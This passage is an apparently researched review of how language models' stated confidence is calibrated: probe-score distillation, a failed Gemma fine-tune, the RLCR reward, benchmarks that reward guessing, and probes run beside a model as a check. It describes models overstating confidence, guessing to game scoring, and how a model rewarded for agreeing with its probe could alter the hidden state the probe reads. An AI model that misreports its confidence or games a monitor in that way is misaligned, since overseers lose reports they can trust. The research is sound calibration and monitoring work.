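The higher AUROCs show that the models learned to do more than state lower numbers. Rescaling Qwen's original confidence worked very well on trivia, with an ECE of 0.013, but it left an ECE of 0.274 on the other sets and could not improve the AUROC. Fine-tuning on responses with their original numbers left the ECE on the other sets at 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe's scores, not the extra training.

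Qwen learned less when the label was the more obvious choice, the share of the model's sampled answers that were right, than when it was the average probe score. Its ECE on the other sets was 0.227 with this label. The share was nevertheless more accurate. With ten samples, it was typically within 0.08 of the model's true accuracy on a question, while the average probe score was off by 0.19.

To find out why, the researchers built labels that combined the ranking from one source with the range of values from the other. Labels with the probe's ranking and the measured accuracies' values gave an ECE of 0.145, and the reverse combination gave 0.233, so the ranking matters more than the range of values. Xi and colleagues suggest that the retrained model can learn to reproduce the probe's score because that score depends only on what the hidden state encodes. Measured accuracy also varies in ways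 that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise these for each training question.

### A failed attempt on Gemma and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how easily such training can fail. The study followed a plan registered in advance. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. (The paper calls this self-consistency, but counting right answers requires an answer key.)

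Training used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching Gemma false answers. Of the 1,107 questions left, 963 had a target confidence of 95%, and a model can match such targets almost perfectly by writing "95%" every time. After training, Gemma's AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the study failed under its registered rules.

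A second, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement depended on the targets and not just on practice with the format. Evidently, a model needs training examples in which doubt is appropriate to learn to express doubt.

Gemma still didn't learn graded confidence. It had got all ten answers right or all ten wrong on 85% of the training questions, so most of the confidence targets were at the extremes. On 1,000 new questions, it stated 5% confidence for 494 answers (22% were right) and 95% for 498 answers (77% were right). Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would fix the calibration. The loss of accuracy is harder to fix. It was almost the same in both attempts, so training on false answers is unlikely to be the main cause. The evidence for the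 improvement also comes from a single training run of one small model.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also improve stated confidence through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

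$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
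|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

A scoring rule is called proper if honest probabilities earn the best average score. The maximum average score here, $p^2$, also rises with $p$, the probability that the answer is right, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The squared penalty never exceeds 1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this limit keeps a model from scoring higher by giving deliberately wrong answers. A logarithmic penalty is also proper but has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, the honest answer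 scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is higher than the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse and that RLCR improves it. Xi and colleagues quote its results for a 7-billion-parameter model, which had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.73 on trivia, which it had not trained on. On SimpleQA, a much harder set where it got 12% right, its ECE was 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

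The formula shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration, not a guarantee. When Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, with only light tuning, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. One possible reason is that a model that almost always states high confidence rarely produces a low number for training to reward.

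Even after successful training, a model's stated confidence can leave out available information about whether its answers are correct. Xu and colleagues compared the confidence stated by an RLCR-trained model with the scores of a correctness estimator they trained separately. The estimator's AUROC was 0.161 higher on questions like those in training and 0.078 higher on other kinds.

### Tests that reward guessing

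In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that standard training and testing teach models to guess. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". They propose changing how widely used tests are scored, because adding a few new tests for made-up answers would leave the incentive to guess in place.

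RLCR still gives models an incentive to guess. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.04, but only if the model states its confidence as 20%. A test that ignores stated confidence gives the same score to honest and overconfident guessers, but a lower score to models that decline to answer.

Models rarely label their guesses without being asked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). When a question left out a detail needed to answer it, such as who or what it referred to, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail.

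Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that compares AI models, does penalise wrong answers. An error cancels out a right answer, and declining costs nothing, so guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partially. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra accompanied Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

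| Model and effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |

The rate can change quickly between models from the same developer. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

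These figures measure how often models guess. They don't measure internal uncertainty, because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model's token probabilities favoured it strongly or barely. A model could also lower its rate without any self-knowledge, by declining questions at random. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a rate of 100%. If it declined a random half of them, it would get about 30 right and 20 wrong, and its rate would fall to 20/70, or 29%. Its accuracy would also halve, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's improvement can't have come from random refusals, because its accuracy did not fall.

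### Running a probe beside the model

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can run a probe while the model answers. The probe adds almost no computation. Software could then flag an answer if the stated confidence exceeds the probe's score by, say, 25 percentage points.

Comparing a model's stated confidence with a probe's estimate catches misleading statements of confidence rather than wrong answers. If the model states 20% and the probe gives 15%, the answer is probably wrong, but the user can already tell that from the stated 20%. A developer who only wants to find wrong answers could use the probe's score alone.

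Data from Xi and colleagues suggest that the check could work well on familiar questions. They sorted 1,000 trivia questions into ten equal groups by Qwen's original stated confidence. Four of the groups show the pattern:

| Group | Average stated confidence | Average probe score | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.68 | 0.19 | 14% |
| Fourth | 0.91 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Fifth | 0.94 | 0.84 | 89% |
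| Highest | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99% |

Stated confidence barely differed between the fourth and fifth groups, although accuracy differed by 34 percentage points. The gap between stated confidence and the probe's score was much larger in the fourth group, where the model was overconfident.

The probe is much better at telling questions apart than at telling apart answers to the same question, so a flag is little evidence of whether another answer from the same model would be better. When the researchers picked the sampled answer with the highest probe score, they did about as well as when they picked the most common answer.

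### When the check fails

The probe's scores can be poorly calibrated on new kinds of questions. The trivia probe was trained on questions that Qwen got right 73% of the time. On mathematics problems, where Qwen was right 94% of the time, the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.864), but its ECE was 0.398. With so few wrong answers, an error that large must come mainly from scores that are too low. Qwen's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045 on the same problems, so comparing the two would raise many false alarms. Refitting the probe's scale on some mathematics problems could prevent this, but only if the developer knows that the questions have changed.

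The probe can also share the model's confident errors. Xi and colleagues repeated their study on multiple-choice questions, and asked each test question with its options in four different orders:

| Qwen's usual answer | Answers right | Stated confidence | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every order | 99% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Changed with the order | 42% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Same wrong answer in every order | 4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

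The average gap is 0.28 for answers that changed with the order but 0.22 for consistent errors, so a threshold of 0.25 would tend to miss the errors that most need catching. Retraining didn't help, because the model's average stated confidence in its own consistent errors was still 0.69 afterward. The probe scores these errors lower than right answers, but its scores still rate them as more likely right than wrong.

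Further training can change the hidden states that the probe reads. Xu and colleagues alternated between training a model and updating its correctness estimator on fresh answers, because an estimator fitted to old answers might not suit new ones. Training a model to discuss its confidence may also make its hidden states harder to read. In their comparison, an estimator usually did worse on answers from a model trained with RLCR than on answers from a model rewarded only for being right.

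Rewarding a model for agreeing with its probe would be riskier. The model could earn the reward by changing the hidden state that the probe reads while still stating 95% confidence. Xi and colleagues avoided this by scoring all the responses before training began. But a model trained to imitate a probe will agree with it even when both are wrong, so that probe can no longer be an independent check.

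### Is the retrained model reporting its own uncertainty?

Training can make a model's stated confidence accurate without making it depend on the model's own uncertainty. The model might learn to state 20% confidence on questions about obscure painters and 95% on questions about capital cities. If it later learned about the painters from new documents, it would still state 20%, which would then be too low.

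The retraining studies don't show whether this happened. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* acknowledges that Gemma may have learned to recognise surface features of easy and hard questions. The control with shuffled targets can't rule this out, just as shuffled labels can't for a probe. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the probe read the hidden states of the reasoning model, but the retrained model started from the base version, so it learned from scores that described a different, though closely related, model. It learned the probe's ranking more easily, but if the probe partly relies on the wording of a question, the retrained model may have learned that part of the ranking from the wording too.

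An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by changing what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers would first train a model to state accurate confidence on ordinary questions. They would then make several copies and teach each copy about the same invented people, without any further training on confidence. Every copy would read each name equally often, but the documents would treat the birth years differently:

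| What the documents give as the birth year | Confidence if it follows the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The true year every time | High |
| One year in half of the documents, another in the rest | About 50% |
| No year | Low |
| The same false year every time | High, although the answer is wrong |

Each name would get a different treatment in each copy. If stated confidence depends only on the wording of the question or the familiarity of the name, it should be about the same in every copy. If it depends on the model's own uncertainty, it should vary between copies in line with the table.

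The researchers would have to sample answers to confirm that the documents had produced the intended spread of years. They should also ask for confidence without written reasoning, since a model that had just written "1912, or perhaps 1915" could base its stated confidence on that text. Finally, they could swap hidden states between a name with one year and a name with two, as Kumaran and colleagues did at Gemma's line break. If the stated confidence followed the swapped state, this would be direct evidence that it depends on an internal state that differs when the model's answers are split between two years rather than settled on one.
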